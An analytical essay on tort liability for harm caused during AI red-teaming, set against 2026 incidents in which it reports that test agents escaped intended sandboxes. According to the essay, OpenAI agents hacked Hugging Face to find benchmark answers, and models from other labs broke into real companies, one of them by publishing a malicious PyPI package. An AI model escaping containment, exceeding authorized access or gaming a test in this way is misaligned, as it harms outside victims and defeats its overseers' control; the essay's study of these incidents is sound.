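# Does liability for harm done in testing discourage the adversarial testing that AI safety needs?

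## What adversarial testing is and which liability rules can apply to it

Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, means trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its faults. AI developers use it to learn, for example, whether someone can trick a model into helping with a crime, or whether the model will break rules on its own to finish a task. Most tests endanger nobody, but some can damage the property of people who never agreed to take part, and liability rules then determine who bears the loss.

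Suppose a developer wants to test whether an AI agent (a model that can run programs and act over a network by itself) will break into other computers if it has the chance. The developer can run the agent in a sealed copy of a company's network or on a connected network, where it can reach real websites and other people's computers. The developer may learn more from the connected test, since any copy leaves things out and the agent may detect that it is in one. But the agent may also damage the systems of a firm that doesn't know about the test. A developer that must pay for such damage might take more precautions in the connected test, use the sealed copy instead, or give up the test. Its choice depends largely on which legal rule applies.

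### Tests and testers

The safest tests consist of automated prompts: a program, often another language model, sends thousands of hostile requests and records the answers. In a sealed environment, the agent can also act on tools, files and an imitation network, with no intended route out. A configuration mistake can leave such a test connected to outside systems when its designers thought it was sealed. Some developers may instead find a consenting partner, such as a bank that lets the agent attack its working systems under a contract. That is already a live trial, meaning a test that can affect real people, property or computer systems. The bank's consent does not cover its customers and suppliers, who remain outsiders, meaning people or organizations that did not agree to take part. A live trial on the open internet or a public road has no such contract and may affect anyone who happens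 to be there.

Which liability rules apply also depends on who runs the test. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a red team in computer security was originally a group with authority to imitate an attacker, while in AI the term also covers people who test a released model without the company's explicit consent. A developer's own staff test with full access, and the developer, as their employer, is liable for their carelessness. A hired evaluator works under a contract, which may contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's legal losses. The indemnity matters because a small evaluator may be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay what a court could award and so is not fully deterred by it. An independent researcher usually has an ordinary account and no contract beyond the terms of service. Longpre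 and colleagues report that such researchers fear the developer will suspend or sue them, and they propose a safe harbor, a promise of protection for researchers who keep to stated conditions. A developer's promise not to sue would not prevent a lawsuit by a third party whose server the researcher damaged.

Testing harm is damage that the test itself causes, and deployment harm is damage after release from a fault that testing might have found. A live trial can add to testing harm and reduce deployment harm, so a rule based only on the test can mislead. Writing on AI liability has mostly concerned release, but the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that serious risks can also arise during development and internal use. Products liability fits those risks badly because it makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective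 products (*Insuring emerging risks*, 2025), and the developer has usually sold nothing before release.

Volunteers in a test have consented to it, and users have accepted terms of service. Injured employees can normally claim workers' compensation. An outsider has none of these arrangements and must rely mainly on tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them.

### One accident under four rules

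An accident from the early rocket industry shows how much the choice of liability rule matters. On May 12, 1962, the Lockheed Propulsion Company fired a rocket motor for 132 seconds, mounted nose-down on a stand in a California valley. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co* (1967), it was reputedly the largest solid-fuel motor test-fired up to then. The owners of a neighboring ranch had asked the company not to run the test. Its lawyer replied that stopping would not be practical and that the company would take care of any damage. Eighty minutes after the test began, the ranch's well water turned muddy. The well's casing had sheared 95 feet down, and a replacement well never gave reliably drinkable water. An appraiser valued the ranch at $206,000 with the old well and $60,000 without water.

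Under **negligence**, a party must pay only for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, and the owners' evidence did not prove such a lack. Their expert thought a heavier stand would have reduced the vibration, but the jury heard no evidence that prudent engineers would have built one, and jurors could not judge rocket testing from their own experience. The judges also refused to infer carelessness from the damage alone. But they allowed the owners to try the negligence claim again, because the trial judge had wrongly excluded expert testimony about where the stand should have been placed.

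Victims of a new kind of AI test could face the same obstacle. Courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, as an article on Lawfare explains. That helps victims only where standards exist. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence, without further proof, when a model behaves much as a human criminal would. This inference seems weaker for adversarial tests than for released products, because a red team is trying to provoke misconduct. The misconduct alone is therefore weak evidence that the team was careless, and the agent's access to an outsider's computer is stronger evidence.

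**Strict liability** is a duty to pay for harm one causes, even without carelessness. The California Court of Appeal held that it applied to this test firing. The court reasoned that the company ran the enterprise for profit and could pass the loss on to the public, and that it would be unjust to leave the loss with an innocent neighbor. The judges sent the case back for trial, where the owners still had to persuade a jury that the firing had broken the well.

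**Immunity** protects a defendant from a claim that would otherwise succeed. The motor belonged to the US Air Force, and the judges assumed that the owners could not sue the federal government without proving fault. The U.S. Supreme Court later applied that limit to sonic boom damage from military aircraft in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972). Lockheed argued that a government contractor should have the same protection. The California judges refused, although an Iowa court had protected a blasting contractor in 1959. If they had agreed and the owners had failed to prove negligence, the owners would have borne the loss. An AI developer that runs tests for a government agency could try the same argument.

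**No-fault compensation** is payment to an injured person without proof that anyone was careless, usually from insurance or a fund. If California had run such a fund for rocket tests, the owners would have shown that the firing damaged their well and received an amount set by a schedule, with no dispute about engineering practice. This resembles strict liability for the victim, but it can be very different for the company, because a fund that charges every tester the same levy gives none of them a reason to be more careful. Charging higher levies to testers with worse accident records would restore some of that incentive.

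### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for the rocket test came from a category of judge-made law that courts call ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous activities. Judges take its criteria largely from the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of American case law. The version used in 1967 had two conditions: the activity carries a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care cannot eliminate, and it is not a matter of common usage. The Second Restatement, whose text appears in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 460. Strict Liability for Ultrahazardous Activities* (2025), has six factors for the judge to weigh:

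- a high degree of risk of some harm
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is uncommon
- its unsuitability to the place where it happens
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The newer Third Restatement is stricter on one point: common usage rules the category out altogether.

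Whether AI testing belongs in this category is unsettled. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI in general belongs there because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do. An essay in Tech Policy Press compares advanced AI with dynamite blasting, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. To decide whether an activity is common, California courts ask whether "the great mass of mankind" or many people in the community carry it on, according to the legal research service Trellis. A live trial of a new agent seems uncommon by that test, since few organizations can build and test a frontier model.

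Ramakrishnan doubts that the classification would last, because more developers will soon have models with dangerous abilities, which will make the activity harder to call uncommon. He adds that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from how they are used. That objection is weaker for testing, since the developer running the test is also the one using the agent.

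The hardest thing for a plaintiff to show is probably that reasonable care could not have removed the risk. If testing in a sealed copy of the network would have prevented the accident, a judge can find that care could have removed the risk and that negligence law is enough. The plaintiff would have to argue that seals fail even when competent people build them, or that the developer could not have learned what it needed from a sealed test. Location also matters. In the rocket case, Lockheed cited an older decision about dynamite blasting on a wild mountainside, where the crew had no reason to expect a passerby. The judges distinguished that decision because Lockheed knew about the ranch, which its land bordered on three sides. Testing in a well-sealed environment is somewhat like blasting on that mountainside, but an agent with an internet connection can reach people anywhere.

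Even if courts classify an activity as abnormally dangerous, some victims might not be compensated. The Restatement covers only harm to "the person, land or chattels of another" (chattels are movable property), and only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. An agent that copies a firm's files or takes its website offline may cause purely financial loss, for which tort law often gives no remedy. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care in negligence to cover some of these losses.

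A legislature could settle the classification by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill the advocacy group wrote for US states, would classify developing, training and releasing frontier models as abnormally dangerous. The bill covers only catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, at least 500 people with substantial injury or illness, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage over a year. So a test that wrecked one company's servers would normally still fall under ordinary law.

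### Damages, public enforcement and criminal law

The rules so far concern damages, the money an injured party can claim. A public authority can also bring a case, seeking penalties or an order to stop, and a prosecutor can charge a crime such as unauthorized access to a computer. Private and public cases can arise from the same test. After OpenAI's agents allegedly hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, a nonprofit brought a civil suit under California's computer crime statute (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), and the state's attorney general filed a separate action (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The nonprofit also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

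Protection against one kind of legal action does not necessarily cover others. In guidance from 2022, the US Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That guidance does not stop a company from suing a researcher for breaking its terms of service, which Longpre and colleagues say many researchers fear. A partner that signs a waiver before a live trial likewise gives up its own claim but not the attorney general's. A proposal to "protect testing from liability" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whose claims it would block.

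### Care and amount of activity

Liability can change both how carefully a developer runs a test and whether the developer runs it at all. Economists call these the level of care and the level of activity. The usual illustration, which Ramakrishnan repeats, is a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at more risk, but hardly any court would call the choice of route negligent, so under a negligence rule a careful driver pays nothing for that risk. Under strict liability the driver would pay for any accident along the way, and would take the long route only if the view were worth it.

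The same reasoning applies to tests. Suppose that, after every reasonable precaution, a connected test still has a 1% chance of doing $5 million of damage to outsiders, an expected damage of $50,000. Both negligence and strict liability give the developer a reason to take those precautions, but under negligence a careful developer pays for none of the remaining damage. Under strict liability it must add $50,000 to the cost of each test, and it will drop any test whose findings are worth less to it than the full cost. Dropping a test may be a mistake if its findings would have been worth far more to the public than to the developer.

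Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law covers the decision to do something dangerous in the first place. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for frontier AI, argues that it covers only the precautions taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that courts can find that going ahead was itself careless. He cites a remark by Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's House of Lords, that if cricket on a certain ground creates a substantial risk, nobody should play it there. The rocket case gives Weil a little support, because on negligence the judges considered the site, the stand and the conduct of the firing, but not whether Lockheed should have fired so large a motor at all.

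The line between taking a precaution and choosing a different activity is especially hard to draw for AI tests, because moving an agent from a connected network to a sealed copy could count as either. A court could treat the seal as a precaution that any careful developer would take, or it could treat the connected test as a different, riskier activity that the developer was free to choose. If courts take the first view, negligence liability alone can push developers toward sealed tests, even when only a connected test would have exposed the fault.

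## The AI tests that harmed outsiders in 2026 and the legal response

Most of the accidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 happened in tests that were meant to be isolated from outside systems. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. In the cases the companies have described in detail, the models were not supposed to have open access to the internet. Three lawsuits followed in California, but none sought damages.

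### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said it had been running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. To measure the most the models could do, it had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only approved outside connection was an internal service for installing software packages.

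According to a later technical report from OpenAI, on July 8 agents began using a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the tasks and went looking for them. Between July 11 and July 13, they combined login credentials that people had left exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face was the main outsider affected, but the agents also used accounts belonging to customers of other services, including one account where they stored credentials.

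Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16, still without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network. On July 20, OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face about credentials they had found, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI published its account the next day. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

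OpenAI says the agents were cheating on a test. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing infrastructure that was off limits. It reports that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe, and that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

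The weeks before the breach may matter more to a negligence claim than the breach itself. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden access to the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. A day later, agents found another way out. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

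Unlike the ranch owners in the rocket case, Hugging Face would start with a dated list of warnings written by the defendant, OpenAI. OpenAI could still answer that it had dealt with the flaws it knew of and that nobody can guard against an unknown one. A jury might accept that argument and still think OpenAI should have stopped the tests for longer than two days.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations. All three break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must get into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, had built the environments.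 Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a scanner at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. An internal research model broke into the third organization after scanning about 9,000 possible targets, and stopped when it concluded that this one was real. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. An outsider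 who never learns of a break-in cannot sue under any liability rule, so victims like these depend on the tester to look for the harm and tell them about it.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend. But in September it reported two faults in the models themselves. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task, which Anthropic calls recklessness. When its researchers replayed the PyPI run with clearer signs that the internet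 was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Recklessness is also a legal term, but Anthropic is using it to describe a model, and a court would examine what the company did. In July, Anthropic named precautions that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time. In September, it said the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both statements help a plaintiff who alleges negligence, but they weaken the case for classifying the tests as abnormally dangerous, because they suggest that reasonable care would have been enough to prevent the harm.

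On August 5, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems during a hacking test. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors led to both the Meta and the Anthropic incidents, whereas OpenAI's agent got out through a flaw it had found itself.

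Google had known about its incidents since July but confirmed them only on September 18. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. Here too, the fictional company had a real namesake. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and each time it stopped after identifying the company as real. According to Willison (2026), Google disclosed the incidents after The Wall Street Journal got in touch, and had not thought them worth announcing because the model had done the companies no harm. Google contacted the affected companies, but the reporting does not make clear when.

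It isn't obvious whose carelessness caused the incidents involving Irregular. The firm told Sabin that it had fixed all known issues on its end, and an unnamed source said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Under a negligence rule, a victim might have to investigate that relationship to find out whose mistake had left the connection open, and might end up with a claim against the party less able to pay. Strict liability for the developer would spare the victim this work. The developer could recover the money from its contractor if their contract included an indemnity.

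According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

### The three lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit that invoked California's computer crime statute against OpenAI, filed the first suit on September 29. It brings the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorization. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with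 the hack. Hugging Face is not a party. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit", and the court appears not to have ruled on it by early December.

LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth, and it is harder to prove than negligence. OpenAI says nobody at the company knew about the intrusion while it was happening, so LASST would probably have to persuade a judge that people who saw the warnings in May, June and early July chose not to find out more.

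LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, enacted as AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution could still win an ordinary negligence case, so the section does not create strict liability.

An injunction in this case could affect testing more than an award of damages would. A developer can treat damages as a business expense and keep testing, but it cannot pay to avoid complying with a court order. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz that an injunction would ideally lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. The suit challenges OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' cyber guardrails and to give the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Assigning such tasks is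 hard to defend, but developers remove guardrails to learn what the model itself can do. If a judge found removing them unlawful, much ordinary red-teaming would have to stop.

At least part of the order that LASST requests is narrower than that. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorization, or causing such access, which a careful test that went wrong would not obviously violate. But LASST also wants a general ban on "unlawful or unfair business practices", which would give a judge more discretion.

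In November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, their lawyers, including Whitmer, again seek a court order but no damages. This suit also rests on what the companies allegedly know: that their systems do not consistently act as intended and that no reliable method of controlling them exists. The nonprofits cite further incidents, such as an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police, though some of these may not have involved testing. Their suit targets the development of frontier AI as a whole.

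The nonprofits also quote Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, developers would be unable to pay the damages for the worst accidents.

California's own suit is against OpenAI alone. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code that lets the state ask a court to end a danger to the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages.

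The state alleges several kinds of fault. It says OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its controls. It also calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The claims that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies are negligence arguments.

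In one passage, the attorney general comes closer to the reasoning behind strict liability, arguing that businesses, governments and members of the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The judges in the rocket case said something similar about the innocent neighbor. But they were prepared to make Lockheed pay for a test that nobody had shown to be careless, while California's complaint is about a "failure to adequately secure and monitor" tests. It is hard to see how the state could bring the same case against a developer that had adequately secured and monitored its tests.

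The parties may also dispute what OpenAI knew and when. The attorney general says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alarm came first, on July 19, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The difference is small, but the state uses the late discovery as evidence of poor monitoring.

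### How far the law is from strict liability

None of these suits would establish strict liability for harm done in testing, even if it succeeded. Two depend mainly on what the companies knew, and California also alleges carelessness and deception. A firm whose data an agent had copied would probably receive nothing from any of them, because the plaintiffs are asking for court orders and, in California's case, penalties.

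If Hugging Face sued for its losses under strict liability, it would have to show that OpenAI's agents caused them, and OpenAI has already published an account of how the agents got in. The warnings in May and June would be irrelevant. But a court would first have to classify the test as abnormally dangerous, and then extend strict liability to mostly financial losses, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion and replacing stolen credentials.

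The 2026 incidents may also be poor examples of what strict liability would add. Nearly all of them left decent evidence of carelessness: a connection left open, a fictional company given a real company's name, an alarm that did not stop the test. A victim with a recoverable loss might well win a negligence claim. The choice between negligence and strict liability would matter more if an agent escaped even after developers had corrected these mistakes.

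New safety standards could make negligence easier to prove. In a letter to Meta in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for frontier models. These rules would govern how to run a test, but a victim could also cite a breach of them in court. None of the break-ins described here seems to have come close to the thresholds for strict liability in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

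### What developers changed afterwards

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some tests and redesigned others. On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research prototype. It also imposed strict controls on its infrastructure, which it said came "at the cost of research velocity". The most dangerous workloads can no longer reach the internet, even through another system, and may use only a service that supplies cached material for particular purposes. At the end of July, ExploitGym was still disabled, and OpenAI was not automatically allowing even lower-risk hacking tests to restart.

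Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day its review turned up the first suspicious transcripts. By August 31 it had resumed both its internal tests and those that outside partners run. The default is now a sandbox with no internet access, which the tester must verify before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted scope. Google has said only that its testing partner changed its processes.

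These pauses show a shift from connected tests toward sealed ones, but they are weak evidence about the effect of liability. Both companies say they made the changes in response to the incidents, and they had stopped the tests two months before LASST sued. Their lawyers may have warned them much earlier, and a company that expects to be sued has little reason to announce that it is changing its tests for fear of damages. But a developer with no legal worries might have done the same after finding that its agents had broken into other people's computers. The companies' accounts also do not include how many tests they ran before and after, so it is impossible to tell whether the total fell.

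Some kinds of adversarial testing have grown. OpenAI created an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside the scope of its task, and it is building tools that use OpenAI models to attack its own research environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to have a model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins.

Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as the accidents revealed. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope, as happened in the misconfigured tests. Anthropic has since built simulated versions. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings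 were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about using the results to predict what the models would do on the real internet.

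## The case that liability drives developers away from realistic tests

Anthropic's tests that reached the internet by mistake revealed worse behavior than the audits it had designed to look for such behavior. Critics of strict liability can argue from this that if contact with the real world makes a test both more informative and more dangerous, charging the tester for every accident makes the most useful tests more expensive. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reported that support for strict liability was growing in October 2026, but warned that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. Most of the argument about testing, though, comes from older work on liability and innovation, much of it about drugs and medical devices.

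### Benefits that the tester does not keep

When a developer finds a dangerous fault and publishes it, users are safer, rivals can check their own models and regulators learn what to ask about. But if the test damages an outsider's servers, the developer alone pays under strict liability. Suppose again that a connected test has an expected damage of $50,000, and that its findings are worth $200,000 to other people but only $30,000 to the developer. The developer would skip the test because running it would lose $20,000, even though the total benefits exceed the expected damage by $180,000.

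Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, made the related complaint that tort law "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators of conventional technologies". They imagine a physician, Jane, who invents a new way to stabilize the heads of people injured in car accidents. Her method permanently injures 2% of patients, compared with 5% for the customary method. But courts tend to treat a departure from custom as careless. Doctors who use the customary method may therefore win every lawsuit, while those who use Jane's pay for every failure, and inventors like Jane may give up.

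If sealed tests become the custom in AI, a developer that runs a connected test may look careless for that reason alone. This objection applies to negligence liability. If all doctors were strictly liable, those using the customary method would pay for injuring 5% of their patients and those using Jane's method for injuring 2%, so Jane's method would have the advantage. Strict liability could help realistic tests in the same way, but only if developers also had to pay for the deployment harm that such tests prevent. Parchomovsky and Stein also assumed that inventors expect no tort liability during development, but AI developers can no longer expect that.

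Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, writes in *Liability Externalities and the Law* (2006) that courts mostly apply negligence when an activity's harms and benefits to other people are roughly in balance, and strict liability when the harms far outweigh the benefits. On that view, a live trial whose findings protect millions of users belongs under negligence. But in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), Hylton also considers whether people impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do. Hugging Face's ordinary business put OpenAI at no comparable risk, so this consideration favors strict liability.

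The argument may also understate how much of the benefit of testing developers keep. A developer that fixes a fault before release avoids lawsuits and embarrassment, and customers may pay more for a model they trust. Hylton argues similarly that most patients know medical treatment is worth more to them than its price, so there is no reason to think that doctors provide unusually large benefits that the market ignores. *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* goes further, arguing that patents let inventors capture part of the benefit their inventions bring to others but do little to make them bear the harms. A developer that keeps its findings secret has an especially weak claim to relief, because its rivals and regulators learn nothing from the test.

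### Harm that is easy to trace

Harm done in a test is often easy to trace to the developer, because a test has a date, an operator and usually a log. OpenAI could list which Hugging Face servers its agents had reached and on which days. A nonprofit sued OpenAI eleven weeks after the break-in. According to Lotz, it argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

Harm done in deployment is often harder to attribute to anyone than harm done in testing. A released model with the same fault might give a little help to thousands of criminals through products other companies built on it. Each victim would have to show which model was involved, that the fault made a difference, and that the developer was responsible, not just the product's maker or user. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) observes that harms to people's development "surface slowly and attribute poorly". European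 legislators face the same difficulty. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model.

A strict liability rule that looks neutral can therefore weigh more heavily on tests than on deployment. Suppose developers pay for 90% of testing harm and 10% of deployment harm. A developer that cared only about its legal costs would then accept up to $9 of deployment harm to avoid $1 of testing harm. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

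The incidents of 2026 suggest that the gap is smaller than it looks. An outsider harmed in a test depends on the tester to check its logs, which could take months. Kahn reports that the Anthropic agent behind the false police tip also tried to fill in US visa applications, and that the governments involved heard about both only months later, apparently because Anthropic had just found them in its logs. The White House responded by ordering frontier AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and help repair the damage. If they comply, testing harm will become easier to trace. Records can also help victims after release. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that AI systems generate safety logs automatically while they run, and compares these with the internal safety documents that courts have long admitted in product cases.

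### Losses that are hard to insure

A large developer can budget for a 1% chance of losing $5 million, but not in the same way for a tiny chance of losing more than everything it owns. A small evaluator may be unable to absorb even the $5 million loss. Both would normally buy insurance, but insurers have few past accidents from which to set a price and cannot be sure what courts will decide. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls liability for autonomous agents an open legal question.

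American manufacturers ran into this problem in the 1980s. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, the economist Viscusi recounts that insurers' losses on general liability exceeded their premiums, and that insurers raised their rates and in some extreme cases denied coverage. After many states limited damages in the middle of the decade, losses settled at around 80% of premiums. Viscusi found no rise in product risks that could explain the surge in costs. A manufacturer could therefore have faced higher premiums without becoming less careful.

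Legal costs can end a small line of business even if the company wins in court. Viscusi gives the example of the drug company G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending its intrauterine device against four lawsuits. The device had annual sales of only $11 million, and Searle discontinued it. Legal costs could be even harder to justify for safety tests, many of which bring in no revenue.

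*Torts v. Technology* (2016) defends American tort law against the charge that it is hostile to innovation. It argues that the law lets innovators avoid "potentially existential liability for latent, unknowable risks", and cites the law's general reliance on negligence as one way it accommodates innovation. The same argument weighs against holding live trials to a stricter standard than negligence, at least where the tester could not have known of the danger.

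### Avoiding risky tests without stopping

A developer that stopped red-teaming altogether would attract attention and might weaken its position in court. *Operational Agency* argues that failing to run tests the industry regards as best practice can be evidence of carelessness. But a developer can make its tests less realistic and still show a court that it ran many of them.

A developer can use a weaker simulation, for example by replacing a connected network with a copy that has only a few imitation websites. It can also narrow the test by giving the agent fewer tools or less time, or by choosing scenarios it expects the model to pass. Companies already have commercial reasons to do this. *The Watchtower Imperative* describes evaluations as "scoped to confirm launch readiness rather than maximize failure discovery". Liability would give them another reason, and an outside observer would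 struggle to tell which had shaped a given test.

If a developer contracts out a test, the test still takes place, but anyone it harms may be left with a claim against an evaluator that cannot pay. The developer then avoids paying damages even though no one has taken more care, unless the victim can also sue the developer or the developer has agreed to indemnify the evaluator.

Moving tests abroad is a familiar worry in medicine, where India's rules on paying for trial injuries are the best-known case. Moving would probably help software developers less, because an agent running on a server in another country can still break into a computer in California, and the owner can try to sue at home. A developer testing delivery robots would gain more, because the people in danger would live near the test.

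The developer can also release the model early and let other people find the faults. A developer worried about liability may prefer this because customers have accepted its terms of service and the harm is harder to trace. Attackers will also look for faults. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers planted malicious prompts in generative AI tools at more than ninety organizations during 2025. Early release is the most worrying of the developer's possible responses, since a released model can reach far more people than a test can.

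There is little sign so far that liability has led AI developers to do any of this, apart from the ambiguous shift toward sealed tests in 2026.

### Liability and innovation in other industries

Economists have mostly measured liability's effect on research spending, patents and new products, and their results do not show that liability generally discourages innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Companies with higher expected liability costs innovated more, except at very high cost levels, where they innovated less. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15%. A likely explanation is that companies that expect to pay for injuries invest in safer designs. But the study compared different companies instead of following a change in the law.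 Companies that do more research may attract more claims, and Viscusi later acknowledged that "sorting out causality remains difficult".

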